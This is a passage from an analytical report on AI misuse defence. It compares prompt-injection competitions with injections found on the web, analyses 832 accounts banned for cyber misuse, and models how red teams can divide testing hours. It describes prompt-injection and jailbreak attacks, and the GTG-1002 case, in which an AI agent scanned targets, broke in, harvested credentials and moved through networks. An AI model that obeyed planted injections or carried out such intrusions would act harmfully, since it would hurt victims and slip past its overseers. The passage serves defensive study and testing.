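The competitions and the web differ most in what the attackers wanted. In the Arena, the organisers chose which harmful actions attackers tried to cause. On the web, hardly anyone in Khodayari and Acharya's sample tried to steal data, and many people only wanted AI systems to leave their pages alone.

Attack methods also differ, though partly because of how the researchers looked for injections. Direct commands to replace the AI system's task appear in 99% of the web injections, while explicit commands to override existing rules appear in only 18% of Arena attempts. The two labels aren't identical. More importantly, Khodayari and Acharya found their injections by searching for typical phrases, many of which are commands of this kind. Their search could easily have missed an injection written as a believable note from a colleague,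 a type of attack that Arena participants often wrote.

Prizes also give people a reason to make thousands of attempts and reuse whatever works, while a website owner may plant one sentence and forget about it. Of the affected Common Crawl pages that had an archived copy from a year earlier, about two-thirds already contained an injection then.

Arena participants also knew far more about their target than most real attackers would. They saw the conversation between the user and the agent, knew the exact action they had to cause, and could see the agent's response before trying again. Someone who plants text on a website usually doesn't know what the visiting agent is doing or which tools it has.

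Participants could also choose which model to attack and switch at any time. The organisers hid the models' names and randomised the default choice, and similar numbers of people attacked most of the models. Even so, Gemini 2.5 Pro received 19,600 attempts and Opus 12,000. If participants had divided the same effort differently among the models, the overall success rate would have changed, even with the same models and attacks.

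The researchers describe their success rates as an upper bound on the models' vulnerability to single-turn attacks. That is reasonable for an attacker with less information, but someone with more time or a better idea could succeed more often. The organisers also asked companies to turn off additional filters where possible, so the rates measure the models more than the finished products. Reflection is taking part in a newer three-week competition on Gray Swan's platform that targets the agent software that companies release, which should be closer to what a real attacker faces.

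The web scans cover public pages but not private emails, shared documents or most social media, where an attacker can choose a victim and guess the agent's task. They also count pages rather than the agents that read them. Khodayari and Acharya found lower rates of injection on the 10,000 most popular websites, so agents may come across fewer injections than the page counts suggest. But the attackers in both Zscaler campaigns first pushed their sites up the search results, where agents were more likely to find them. If 1,000 agents a day read such a page, an injection that works 0.5% of the time would hijack about five a day.

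## What 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse asked for

Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 describes unusual operations one at a time, so it can't show what most people who misuse Claude for hacking ask for. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which Anthropic published three months earlier, gives better evidence. It sorts the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse into hundreds of techniques and gives each account a risk score. The most common techniques were poor predictors of a high score.

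### The ATT&CK catalogue

The labels come from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. The American non-profit MITRE maintains it and says it is based on real-world observations (MITRE, 2026). A tactic is what an attacker wants to achieve at some stage of a break-in, such as getting into a network (initial access), avoiding detection (defence evasion) or spreading from one computer to others on the same network (lateral movement). A technique is a way of achieving it, and many techniques have narrower sub-techniques. For example, writing malware is a sub-technique of developing capabilities.

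The study used version 18 of the catalogue, which had 14 tactics. That version had about 690 techniques, including sub-techniques, according to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*.

ATT&CK labels describe what an attacker does to a victim's computers, not how the attacker gets an AI model to help. In a grid with harm categories as rows and methods as columns, the labels divide the cyber misuse row into finer rows but don't subdivide the methods. The study therefore can't show how many of the 832 accounts needed a jailbreak and how many simply asked.

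### How Anthropic chose and labelled the accounts

Anthropic banned the 832 accounts between March 2025 and March 2026, after its automated safeguards or investigators noticed them. It banned others for cyber misuse in the same period, but Guru and colleagues kept only those with enough detail to map onto ATT&CK. They summarized each account's activity and matched the techniques in the summary to ATT&CK techniques. This gave 13,873 observations of 482 techniques, covering all 14 tactics.

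The sample probably contains too many busy accounts, because an account that made only two requests before Anthropic closed it leaves little to map. The typical number of techniques per account is likely to be lower among all the accounts Anthropic banned for cyber misuse than in the sample. A summary can also omit something the user asked for only once, which would make rare techniques look rarer than they are.

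| Activity | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Defence evasion (whole tactic) | 84.4% |
| Developing capabilities of any kind | 69.0% |
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Obfuscation (disguising files or code) | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Disabling or bypassing security tools | 54.9% |
| Hiding malicious code inside a legitimate process | 30.3% |
| Lateral movement (whole tactic) | 6.5% |

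The rows overlap, since the median account used 16 different techniques. Most accounts wanted help preparing an attack, and far fewer used Claude to move around a network after breaking in.

### Two-thirds of accounts or 4% of observations

Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67.3%) wrote malware. If Guru and colleagues counted each account once per technique, malware writing makes up only 4% of the 13,873 observations. Each account adds nearly 17 observations on average, so even a technique that every account used would make up only 6%.

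The study doesn't state this counting rule, but its figures fit it well. The 13,873 observations across 832 accounts average 16.7 per account, close to the median of 16 different techniques. If the researchers had counted repeats, someone who worked on malware in 50 sessions could have added 50 observations, and the average would probably be much higher.

A stricter check uses averages from Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the study, which reports about 16 different techniques per user in the least skilled group and about 20 in the most skilled. If no skill group averaged fewer than 16, counting each account once per technique gives at least 13,312 observations. At most 561 observations, or 4% of the total, could then be repeats of a technique by the same account.

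The lateral movement figures also suggest that the researchers counted each technique once per account. Lateral movement makes up 0.7% of observations, or about 97, from 54 accounts. That is fewer than two per account, which would be strangely low if the researchers had counted every action inside a victim's network.

Cyber misuse appears more concentrated when counted by account than by technique. Two-thirds of accounts write malware, which suggests that one activity dominates, while no single technique has more than about 4% of observations. The effective number of techniques is one divided by the sum of their squared shares. That sum can't exceed the largest share, so the effective number is at least about 25. For the same observations sorted by tactic, it is at most 14, because there are only 14 tactics.

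Both descriptions are useful. A safeguard that stopped all malware writing would affect two in three accounts but leave about 96% of the observed activity unaffected unless the users gave up.

### A risk score that adds instead of multiplying

The study's AI Risk Enablement Score runs from 0 to 100 and is the sum of three components, which Guru and colleagues define as follows.

| Component | Points | What earns points |
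|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear harmful intent, technical skill, threat-intelligence signals, attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | The model's capacity to enable the harm, and the risk of the interface |
| Impact | 0–30 | Scores from safety classifiers, and investigators' assessment of actual or potential consequences |

Claude grades the user's technical skill from the prompts and tool use. Agentic coding tools and the API, which lets other programs send requests to Claude, get the most interface points because they can automate an attack.

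Security analysts traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the product is zero if any of the three is zero. This makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed. Guru and colleagues wanted to know which accounts deserve a defender's attention, and they give two cases in which multiplication would hide something important. In one, a beginner experimenting with a coding tool accidentally produces a working exploit that could spread by itself. In the other, someone with obvious criminal intent builds working malware, but nobody has found a victim yet.

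If the beginner gets 0 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 15 for impact, the sum is 45, close to the average for the whole sample, but the product is zero. Adding the scores is better for deciding whom to investigate, because investigators would want to know about that exploit.

It also makes the total harder to interpret. A determined criminal who got little help could also score 45, with 33 points for threat, 7 for vulnerability and 5 for impact. The beginner's exploit isn't a misuse attempt, because the user had no harmful aim. Guru and colleagues accept that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. A score of 60 also doesn't mean twice the expected harm of a score of 30, so a red team shouldn't use these scores directly to weight its hours by severity.

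### Common techniques don't mark dangerous accounts

The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832. According to Guru and colleagues, no other technique predicted the score nearly as well. Other work inside a compromised network was also associated with high scores. Copying stored login details, logging in to other machines remotely and planting hidden programs on web servers were three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as in the whole sample.

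Those multiples may be based on very few cases. Fewer than 12 accounts used Claude for remote services, the technique of logging in to other machines. Verizon analysed 793 accounts from the first 11 months of the same data and reports that under 1%, or at most seven accounts, were high or critical risk.

Defence evasion and phishing were about equally common among the highest-risk and lowest-risk accounts. This is partly because a very common technique can't single out a small dangerous group. Since 84.4% of all accounts used defence evasion, it could be at most 1.18 times as common among the highest-risk accounts as among all accounts, even if every highest-risk account used it. For lateral movement, which 6.5% of accounts used, the limit is about 15 times.

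The number of techniques was also a weak guide to the risk score. The correlation was 0.27, so a straight-line relationship accounts for only about 7% of the variation in scores. The number of techniques also has little to do with skill, since the least and most skilled users had similar averages.

The highest-scoring case was GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a state-sponsored espionage operation that it reported in November 2025. The operation received the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 techniques across 13 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The operation stood out because its operators had connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to ordinary security-testing tools and let it work largely by itself. Claude scanned the targets, broke in, collected login details and moved through the network, while people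 set the direction and controlled the final removal of data.

Lateral movement is a better sign of danger than malware writing, but still a rough one. If the share of high- and critical-risk accounts was also under 1% in the full sample, at most eight of the 832 accounts were in those tiers, so at least 46 of the 54 that used lateral movement were low or medium risk.

### Is the finding built into the score?

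An account that is active inside somebody's network has a victim, so investigators have more consequences to assess and will tend to give it more impact points. The classifiers may also react more strongly to requests about a live break-in than to requests for code. In both cases, lateral movement directly raises the score. Accounts with lateral movement score about 10 points higher, which is only a third of the impact component, so this effect could account for the whole gap.

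Guru and colleagues tested for one kind of circularity by removing technical skill from the score and ranking the accounts again. The top six stayed in the same order, and the two rankings of all 832 accounts had a correlation of 0.96. Skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score.

This shows that the ranking doesn't depend much on skill, but a total always correlates strongly with what is left after removing a small part of it. If skill points varied roughly a third as much as the other points combined, and the two had a correlation of 0.28, we would expect the total with and without skill points to correlate at about 0.96. The test also keeps the impact points, which are the most likely source of circularity for lateral movement.

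A more direct test would be to remove every input that depends on activity inside a network and see how much of the 10-point gap remains. An even better test would have investigators who hadn't seen the list of techniques judge the harm from outside evidence, such as confirmed break-ins. Without such a test, we know that Anthropic is more worried about accounts that use lateral movement, but we don't know how much more harm those accounts do.

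The study's claim about interfaces has a similar problem. Guru and colleagues found no statistically detectable difference in risk between accounts that used only the chat website, only the API or only coding tools, and concluded that the choice of interface doesn't distinguish dangerous users. But accounts get more points in the risk score for using the API or coding tools. If the totals are equal, chat users may have scored higher on everything else. Comparing the groups without the interface points would show whether they did.

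However, this circularity makes the finding that breadth correlates only weakly with risk more convincing. Verizon lists the number of detection hits among the signals behind Anthropic's risk ratings, and someone who tries many techniques will probably set off more detectors. That should have made the correlation stronger.

### The rise in medium-risk accounts

The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months of the study to 56.1% in the second six months. If each half contained about 400 accounts and the accounts were independent, the difference would be more than six times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

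Very few accounts are high or critical risk, so nearly all of this shift is from low to medium. It might not require a large change in scores. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, raising every score by about 6 points would increase the share above a fixed threshold from 33.5% to 56.1%.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Improved detectors could catch more of the careful users that Anthropic previously missed. Classifier scores also feed into the impact component, so a change in the classifiers could raise the score of an account whose behavior hasn't changed. The researchers still believe that attackers changed too, and point to more requests for work inside networks. Between the two halves, observations of account discovery (finding out which user accounts exist on a system) rose by 8.9% and automated data theft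 by 6.2%, while developing capabilities fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%.

These changes look too small to explain the jump. The median number of techniques stayed at 16, and the researchers say the most common techniques barely changed. Even if the share of accounts using lateral movement had doubled from 6.5% to 13%, a 10-point gap between those accounts and the rest would have raised the average score by less than one point. Another part of the score probably changed. For instance, newer Claude models could have earned more points for their capacity to help, in which case the danger would really have increased even if attackers asked for the same things. A shift towards coding tools would also have added interface points.

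Anthropic could narrow down the cause by rescoring the first half's accounts with the second half's classifiers and rules. If many accounts moved from low to medium risk, better measurement would explain much of the change.

The 832 accounts can't support the study's claim that the number of people using AI for cyber operations is growing, because they are a selection of the accounts Anthropic caught. Anthropic is extending its detectors to catch the techniques that go with high scores, so those techniques will probably look more common in future samples.

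### Comparison with ordinary break-ins

Anthropic supplied the accounts for both the study and Verizon's analysis, so the analysis isn't an independent check on the study. However, Verizon could compare the accounts with more than 22,000 confirmed breaches.

When users asked for help getting into a network, 44% of the techniques were forms of phishing and 32% involved exploiting software vulnerabilities. The order is reversed in real breaches, where attackers got in through vulnerabilities in 31% of cases and through phishing in 16%, a figure from *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Munera, 2026). Phishing's share of breaches has hardly changed in recent years.

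Verizon suggests that AI may help weaker attackers write convincing messages without making those messages more successful against organisations. Its data doesn't cover fraud against individuals, where AI might help more. The percentages also aren't directly comparable, because the first pair counts requests for help, many of which may never have led to an attack, while the second counts only successful break-ins. If phishing is easy to try and usually fails, it will be common among requests and rarer among breaches even if AI improves it.

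Verizon also checked whether AI gives attackers access to unusual techniques. For each observed technique, it counted the known malicious programs and hacking tools in MITRE's catalogue that use it. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of observations involved a technique with one known example or none. Most users therefore wanted help with techniques that attackers already use and defenders know about.

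This is reasonable evidence that AI mostly speeds up familiar work, but it can't rule out new techniques. The labels all come from a catalogue of past behaviour, so a new technique would either go unlabelled or get the nearest existing label.

The accounts differed most from reported attacks in activity inside the network. Verizon found that attackers copied login details from a computer's memory in 20% of a subset of incidents with detailed records, and in 34% of threat-intelligence reports. Cisco Talos (2026), a security company's research group, reports that remote desktop software was the most common way attackers moved between computers in the break-ins it investigated in the second half of 2025. Fewer than 12 of the 832 accounts, or under 1.5%, used Claude for remote services of this kind.

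One possible reason is that attackers don't need AI for this step. Someone with a stolen password can log in with the same software the victim's staff use. Verizon reports that attackers' use of legitimate remote-management tools grew 240% in a year.

The denominators differ too. Every case in Verizon's incident data involves a security failure at a real organisation, whereas many of the 832 accounts may never have got into a network. If, say, only 80 did, the 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement would be about two-thirds of those that had the opportunity, and the low overall figure would mostly reflect how few attackers got that far. Readers could check this if Anthropic published how many accounts showed signs of access to a victim's system, and how common each technique was among those accounts.

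### Behaviour with no label

All 13,873 observations fitted somewhere in ATT&CK, but Guru and colleagues point out that the catalogue had no label for the behaviour that made GTG-1002 unusual. An AI agent had chosen the order of the steps and carried them out with little human help. The scanning, the break-in and the lateral movement could only be recorded as separate techniques, so the account would have looked ordinary to an analyst who saw only the list.

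MITRE has since split defence evasion, the tactic that 84.4% of accounts used, into two tactics called Stealth and Defense Impairment (*Updates*, April 2026). Repeating the study with the new version would give a different share for the most common tactic, even with the same accounts. MITRE's *Updates* for October 2026 describes a further version that adds techniques focused on AI or made possible by it. If these cover agents that run attacks by themselves, Anthropic could relabel the 832 accounts and see whether the new labels identify dangerous users better than lateral movement does.

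## Dividing red-team hours by frequency, severity and difficulty

The most common techniques among the 832 banned accounts were poor signs of danger, so a red team that tested only those could miss the worst weaknesses. A better way to divide the team's hours is to consider frequency, severity and how hard each weakness is to find. The calculation is simplest if we assume that attackers keep using the same methods after the team fixes weaknesses, although real attackers adapt.

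### Testing in proportion to use

Software testers have long faced a similar choice. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) proposed dividing development and testing effort according to an operational profile, a numerical description of how people will use a system. Testers list what the system does, estimate how often each operation will occur and divide their tests in the same proportions. In an example from slides by Musa (1999), fax calls make up 15% of a telephone system's work, so they get 15% of the test cases.

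Testing each operation in proportion to its use makes sense because a fault in a common operation will usually cause more failures than one in a rare operation. If a deadline cuts testing short, the most-used operations will already have had the most tests. And because the tests resemble real use, the share that fail is an estimate of how often the product will fail for its users.

A red team's operational profile would be the share of misuse attempts in each cell of the grid. A provider could estimate these shares from its own traffic, though the detection problems described earlier would affect the estimates. But dividing hours by these shares alone would treat every failure as equally bad. *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* (Williams, 2014), a tutorial on Musa's method, instead teaches testers to combine the profile with information about how critical each operation is.

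### When hunting for faults works better

Many testers ignore the profile and look for faults where they expect to find them. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, call this debug testing and compare it with operational testing, which draws inputs at random from real use. They judge each method by how often the program still fails after testers fix the faults they found.

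Suppose a program has a single fault. An input from real use triggers it with probability q, and a debug test triggers it with probability d. After T tests, the expected failure rate is q(1 − q)^T with operational testing and q(1 − d)^T with debug testing, so debug testing is better when d is larger than q. If debug tests take more resources, d has to exceed q by enough to make up for the difference.

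With several faults, the expected failure rate is the sum of these terms. In debug testing, the testers may find one fault after another that users would hardly ever encounter, while missing a fault that users encounter often. Frankl and colleagues call this the "debugger's nightmare".

The better method can also depend on how much testing is done. In one of their examples, a program has one large fault that affects one use in 1,000 and 19 small faults that each affect one in 10,000. The debug testers are good at finding the large fault but almost never find the small ones. After 400 tests, debug testing leaves a failure rate of 0.00226, slightly better than the 0.00250 from operational testing. The two methods are level after about 1,318 tests. After 10,000, operational testing has reduced the rate to 0.0007, while debug testing has stalled at 0.0019.

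Another example shows why the number of weaknesses found can be a misleading measure of a red team's success. A program has one fault that affects 1% of uses and five that each affect 0.1%, and the testers can run six tests. In one scenario, debug testers have a 97% chance of finding at least one fault, compared with 9% for operational testers. But most of the faults debug testers find are minor, so they have only a 4.1% chance of getting the failure rate down to 1%, compared with 5.8% for operational testers.

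Operational testing will hardly ever trigger a very rare failure. Frankl and colleagues conclude that, in that case, debug testing is the only hope of further improvement, though it guarantees none. Weapons misuse is one such rare failure, and its severity is another reason to look for it deliberately. Frankl and colleagues leave severity out of their model, but note that testers could apply the results separately to failures at each severity level.

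A team can use more than one method. Cotroneo, Pietrantuono and Russo (2013) study one such combination in *Combining Operational and Debug Testing for Improving Reliability*. For products built on language models, Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, lists misuse as one of six separate risks, partly to justify dedicated red-teaming in addition to ordinary functional tests. A team still needs a way to decide how many hours each cell should get.

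### A rule from the search for submarines

The US Navy faced a version of this problem during the Second World War. Search theory began with Bernard Koopman and his colleagues in the Navy's antisubmarine research group (Richardson, 1986, *Search Theory*). Its basic problem is how to divide a fixed amount of searching to maximise the chance of finding an object (De Guenin, 1961, *Optimum Distribution of Effort*). Koopman (1957) completed a three-part account of the theory, and Lawrence Stone extended it in the 1970s. The US Coast Guard's search-and-rescue planning system still relies on it (Hong, 2026, *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*).

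For a red team, the cells in the grid correspond to the areas of sea, and a weakness corresponds to the submarine. The Navy was looking for one submarine in one place, whereas a red team may find a weakness in every cell, and some weaknesses are worse than others. These differences hardly change the mathematics. Iida (1984) had already studied searches in which each location has its own reward.

If a team spends x hours on a cell, the standard formula for its chance of finding the weakness there is 1 − e^(−αx), where α measures how easy the weakness is to find. The formula assumes that every hour has the same chance of success until the team finds the weakness. The average search then takes 1/α hours, so if jailbreaks for biological misuse take about five hours on average, for example, α is about 0.2 per hour.

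Let w be the expected harm that finding and repairing the weakness would avoid. The team wants to divide its hours so as to maximise the total over all cells:

Σ w(1 − e^(−αx)).

One more hour in a cell avoids about wα·e^(−αx) units of harm. The first hour is worth about wα, and later hours are worth less because the team may already have found the weakness. If an extra hour is worth more in one cell than in another, the team can do better by moving time between them. It has the best division when an extra hour is worth the same amount, μ, in every cell that gets any time. Setting wα·e^(−αx) equal to μ and solving for x gives

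x = (1/α) · ln(wα/μ).

If wα is less than μ, this is negative and the cell gets no hours, because even the first hour there is worth less than an hour elsewhere. To find μ, the analyst tries different values until the hours add up to the total available. A lower μ gives every active cell more time.

### An example with 200 hours

Suppose a team has 200 hours for three cells. For simplicity, assume that each cell has one weakness, that every attempt succeeds until the team finds and repairs the weakness, and that none succeeds afterwards. The harm at stake in each cell, w, is the number of attempts multiplied by the severity.

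| Cell | Attempts | Severity | w | α (per hour) | Value of first hour (wα) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.05 | 500 |
| B | 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 0.05 | 250 |
| C | 10 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 0.01 | 200 |

The hours add up to 200 when μ is about 56.4. Cell A then gets 20 × ln(500/56.4), or about 44 hours. Cell B gets about 30 hours and cell C about 127. The next table compares this division with simpler ones.

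| Division | Hours on A | Hours on B | Hours on C | Expected harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By number of attempts | 182 | 18 | 0.2 | 13,000 |
| Equal | 67 | 67 | 67 | 24,200 |
| By harm at stake (w) | 57 | 29 | 114 | 26,800 |
| Best | 44 | 30 | 127 | 27,100 |

Dividing hours in proportion to attempts avoids less than half as much harm as the best division. The team spends 182 hours on A, continuing long after it has almost certainly found the weakness, and only 11 minutes on C. Under the best division, C gets 63% of the hours, although it accounts for less than 0.1% of attempts. The team then has an 89% chance of finding the weakness in A, 77% in B and 72% in C.

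Dividing hours by the harm at stake does almost as well here as the best division, even though it ignores α. A team with little idea how hard each weakness is to find could reasonably start with it.

The best division also depends on the budget. The first 14 hours should all go to A, where an hour is worth most. After that, A and B should share the hours until the total reaches about 23, when an extra hour in either is worth no more than the first hour in C. C should get 71% of the hours beyond that. A team with only 20 hours should therefore spend none of them on C, although C has more harm at stake than A and B combined.

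Cells of middling difficulty can need the most time. If C's weakness took 10 hours to find on average instead of 100, C would get about 54 hours, because the team would probably have found it by then. If it took 1,000 hours, C would get about 82, because each hour would have so little chance of finding it. Teams rarely know α in advance, but they can learn about it while testing.

### How much rests on one guess

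C's severity of 2,000 is a guess, and changing it by factors of ten gives very different divisions.

| Severity of C | Hours on A | Hours on B | Hours on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 107 | 93 | 0 |
| 200 | 77 | 63 | 61 |
| 2,000 | 44 | 30 | 127 |
| 20,000 | 10 | 0 | 190 |

The team would spend no time on C if C's severity were below about 24, and would abandon B if C's severity were 20,000. An analyst could justify almost any division by choosing the right severity, so a team should publish the severities it used along with its hours.

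A wrong guess about severity matters less than one would expect from the table. If the team plans for 2,000 and the true severity is 200, it avoids about 8% less harm than it could have. If the true severity is 20,000, it avoids about 10% less. The losses are this small because the hours depend on the logarithm of w, so a tenfold error in w doesn't cause a tenfold error in hours. But a team that plans for 200 when the true severity is 20,000, a hundredfold error, avoids about 39% less harm than it could have.

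Hong makes a related point about the standard plan for finding a single target, which maximises the chance of success according to the searcher's own beliefs about where the target is. If those beliefs are wrong, another plan can have a better true chance throughout the search. Hong also argues that no one can solve the problem of finding a plan with the best true chance at every moment, which makes sense because anyone who could write such a plan would already know where to look. The standard plan's true chance of success does approach 100% as the search continues, but that is little help to a team with only 200 hours.

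### Where the formula fits badly

The formula assumes that every hour is equally likely to reveal the weakness. De Guenin considered this fairly realistic for many military searches but saw definite drawbacks in other uses. In red-teaming, a tester may need several days to learn enough biology before an attack has any chance of working. Spending only a short time on that cell would then be a waste, so the team should either give it enough time or leave it out.

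A cell may also contain many weaknesses. If the team finds the easy ones first, later hours will be less productive than the formula predicts. The steady growth of successes in the Arena competition is consistent with this, because participants could count the same weakness many times.

A more serious problem is that one weakness can affect several cells, as with universal jailbreaks. The formula would undervalue work on such weaknesses, because each hour spent on them can avoid harm in all of those cells. One solution is to combine the cells that the same fix would protect and add up their w. But the team may not know which cells to combine until it has found the jailbreak.

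### Estimating the overall risk

A red team may also want to estimate the total harm a system allows. This requires dividing effort differently, because the aim is a precise estimate rather than a list of problems to fix.

In 1934, the statistician Jerzy Neyman published the standard rule for dividing a sample among groups, called strata, within a population. To estimate a result for the whole population as precisely as possible, an analyst should sample each group in proportion to its size multiplied by how much the results vary within it. A large group needs more tests, but a group in which every test has the same result needs very few.

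For misuse, the size of a cell is its harm at stake, w. If a share p of attempts succeeds, the variation is √(p(1 − p)), so the number of tests should be proportional to w√(p(1 − p)). Suppose attempts in the example's three cells now succeed 20%, 10% and 1% of the time. The expected harm is 2,000 + 500 + 200 = 2,700 units. Out of 1,000 tests, Neyman's rule would assign 534 to A, 200 to B and 266 to C, and the estimate would have a standard error of about 240. If the team divided the tests by number of attempts, C would get one test and the standard error would be about 2,000, making the estimate almost useless.

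If tests in some cells take longer, the analyst divides each cell's number by the square root of the time per test. The team does not know the success rates at the start, so it has to run a small pilot before applying the rule.

The two aims differ most clearly when nearly every attempt in a cell succeeds. Neyman's rule would give that cell few tests, because the team already knows the success rate. But the cell may be the most urgent to repair, and a team looking for the cause might need many more hours there.

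To estimate risk, the team needs a random sample of the attempts that real misusers make. If it uses its own best attacks, it will learn how badly the safeguards can fail, but not how often they do. Frankl and colleagues make the same distinction for software, saying that debug testing may improve a program but can't show how reliable it has become.

### A safety case for misuse safeguards

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could estimate harm from the hours a red team spends.

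Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents one route to large-scale harm. Red teamers try to get the model to fulfil them, and the developer records how many each person has succeeded with after a given amount of time. When the developer would have banned a red teamer, it tells them but leaves their account open, because interruptions would make the results erratic. It also adds to their time however long a separate team needed to get around a ban.

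The developer then uses a model to work out how many people the delay would deter. It assumes that misusers make the same requests as they would without safeguards, but lose time getting past refusals, filters and bans. Someone who would have had a 10% chance of success after 60 days may now need 100 days to reach the same chance, and many people will give up before then. The expected harm per year is

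R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from one success, p(t) is the chance of success after t days of work and f(t) describes how long people are willing to spend. An attempt here means a project on which a novice spends more than two weeks, not a single request. The developer calculates R for the assistant with its safeguards and for a world without the assistant. The difference is the harm that the assistant adds.

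Suppose there are 20 such projects a year, each success does 1,000 units of harm, and anyone who reaches a certain point in the work has a 10% chance of success. Without safeguards, people using the assistant take 60 days to reach that point, and 30% of them keep going that long. Expected harm is 20 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 1,000, or 600 units a year. With safeguards, it takes 100 days and only 5% keep going, so expected harm falls to 100 units. If only 1% would reach that point without an assistant, expected harm without one is 20 units, so the assistant with safeguards adds 80 units a year.

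A model like this could also help set w for a cell. If a universal jailbreak removed the whole delay, expected harm would rise from 100 to 600 units a year. Finding and fixing the jailbreak before misusers find it would therefore avoid up to 500 units of harm a year.

Clymer and colleagues try to make the estimate cautious by giving the red team advantages. Its members can start with the easiest requests, while a real misuser would need answers in a particular order. They earn more if they break the safeguards, and they hold no shares in the developer. Testing also continues after release, when many more people are looking for jailbreaks. In one simulation, the risk takes three months to pass the developer's limit after a universal jailbreak appears, so a developer that can respond within a month would have enough time. That result depends on illustrative numbers.

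The method is less suitable if someone can do great harm with a few requests, or if there are too many routes to harm for one set of requests to represent. Clymer and colleagues call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, many of them from expert surveys. They also warn that if a developer makes only cautious assumptions, its evaluations may end up "crying wolf".

Accurate severity estimates matter even more here than in dividing hours. R is proportional to D, so if the experts' estimate of damage is ten times too high, the estimated harm is too. The same error would also change the best division of hours, but in the earlier example it lost only about 10% of the achievable benefit. It is therefore reasonable to plan testing with rough severity estimates without relying on them to show that a system is safe.

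### If severities can't be known

Some people will object that severities for the worst harms are guesses. There are very few attacks with weapons of mass destruction to learn from, and an expert could defend figures that differ by a factor of 100. A formula that turns these guesses into 127 hours could make them seem more reliable than they are.

The objection is right about the numbers, but every division of hours implies some severities, so a team can't avoid the problem by refusing to choose them. In the example, dividing hours in proportion to attempts would be best only if a success in C did about 0.6 units of harm, less than a success in A. An equal split would be best if the severities of B and C were about 10 and 350. A team that thinks these figures are absurd already has an opinion about severity and should use it.

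The team can also plan for a range of severities, such as 200, 2,000 or 20,000 for C. The division for 2,000 is at most about 10% short of the best in all three cases, so it is a reasonable choice for a team that wants to do fairly well whichever value is right. But if the three values are equally likely and the team wants to avoid as much harm as possible on average, it should plan for their mean, 7,400, which gives C about 164 hours. That plan does better than the division for 2,000 if the severity is 20,000, but falls 30% short of the best if it is 200. The choice between the two plans depends on how much the team fears the worst case, which the formula can't determine.

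Expert elicitation is a more careful way of collecting such judgements. An organiser asks several experts separately for low, middle and high estimates and their reasons, then lets them revise their figures after seeing the others'. The organiser can also include questions with known answers to see whose ranges are too narrow. This makes the guesses easier to examine, but experts on rare catastrophes get little feedback on their estimates, and a group may share the same mistake.

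If the experts still disagree, the team can average their severity estimates and make one plan, or make a plan for each expert and average the hours. With one expert at each of the three values, averaging the estimates gives C about 164 hours and averaging the plans gives it about 126. Hong shows that averaging the plans can give a better true chance of finding a single target. It also limits the influence of one expert with an extreme estimate, although that expert could be right.

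A minimum number of hours for every cell protects against the worst errors. When C's severity is 20,000, the formula gives B no time. A minimum of 20 hours per cell would give the team a 63% chance of finding B's weakness and reduce the total harm avoided by less than 3%. If C's severity is 20, the same minimum reduces the harm avoided by only about 0.2%. A minimum can't protect against a method that is missing from the grid, so the team should also keep some hours for open-ended attacks.

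## Dividing effort when attackers change their methods

The fixed-attacker rule works well only if people keep using the same methods after a repair, and many won't. Suppose 1,000 people each make one misuse attempt a day, 900 by method A and 100 by method B, and the provider blocks A. If a third of the 900 switch to B and the rest give up, B goes from 100 attempts a day to 400. A team that divided its time in proportion to the old counts would have spent only a tenth of it on B.

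Past frequencies partly reflect gaps in earlier defences, because people repeat and share methods that work. Each time a gap is fixed, the counts become a less reliable guide to future attempts. Even the users of the banned cyber accounts requested a somewhat different mix of techniques in the second half of that study than in the first, although better detection may explain some of the change.

### How quickly a detector goes out of date

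In *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues measured how well a detector trained on early jailbreaks recognises later ones. They assembled about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 honest prompts from February to December 2023 and trained a detector on the first month. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. When they retrained it every week on its own labels, it missed 0.3% of jailbreaks, compared with about 4% without retraining. It wrongly flagged 0.1% of honest prompts in both cases.

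About three-quarters of the jailbreaks are simulated uses, so the exact speed is uncertain. Piet and colleagues simulated ten uses a day by drawing from 76 prompts on a website where visitors voted for the ones that worked. Half of the draws represented novices, who tend to pick the prompts with the most votes, and half represented experienced users, who pick the ones gaining votes fastest. The researchers also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector or try to evade it. If attackers did try, the detector would probably go out of date faster.

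### A game in which the attacker chooses second

Security games are mathematical models for planning protection against an opponent who reacts. In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014), the defender first divides limited protection among several targets, and the attacker studies that division before choosing a target. In *Spatial-Temporal Moving Target Defense* (2020), the defender tries to minimise the expected loss when the attacker knows the plan and responds to it in the best possible way.

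For a red team, the targets are methods. Let c be a method's coverage, the share of attempts by that method that the defences stop after the team's work. If a success is worth v to the attacker, an attempt is worth (1 − c)v on average. Suppose a success with method A is worth 10 and a success with method B is worth 40, and the team has enough effort for the two methods' coverage to add up to 1.

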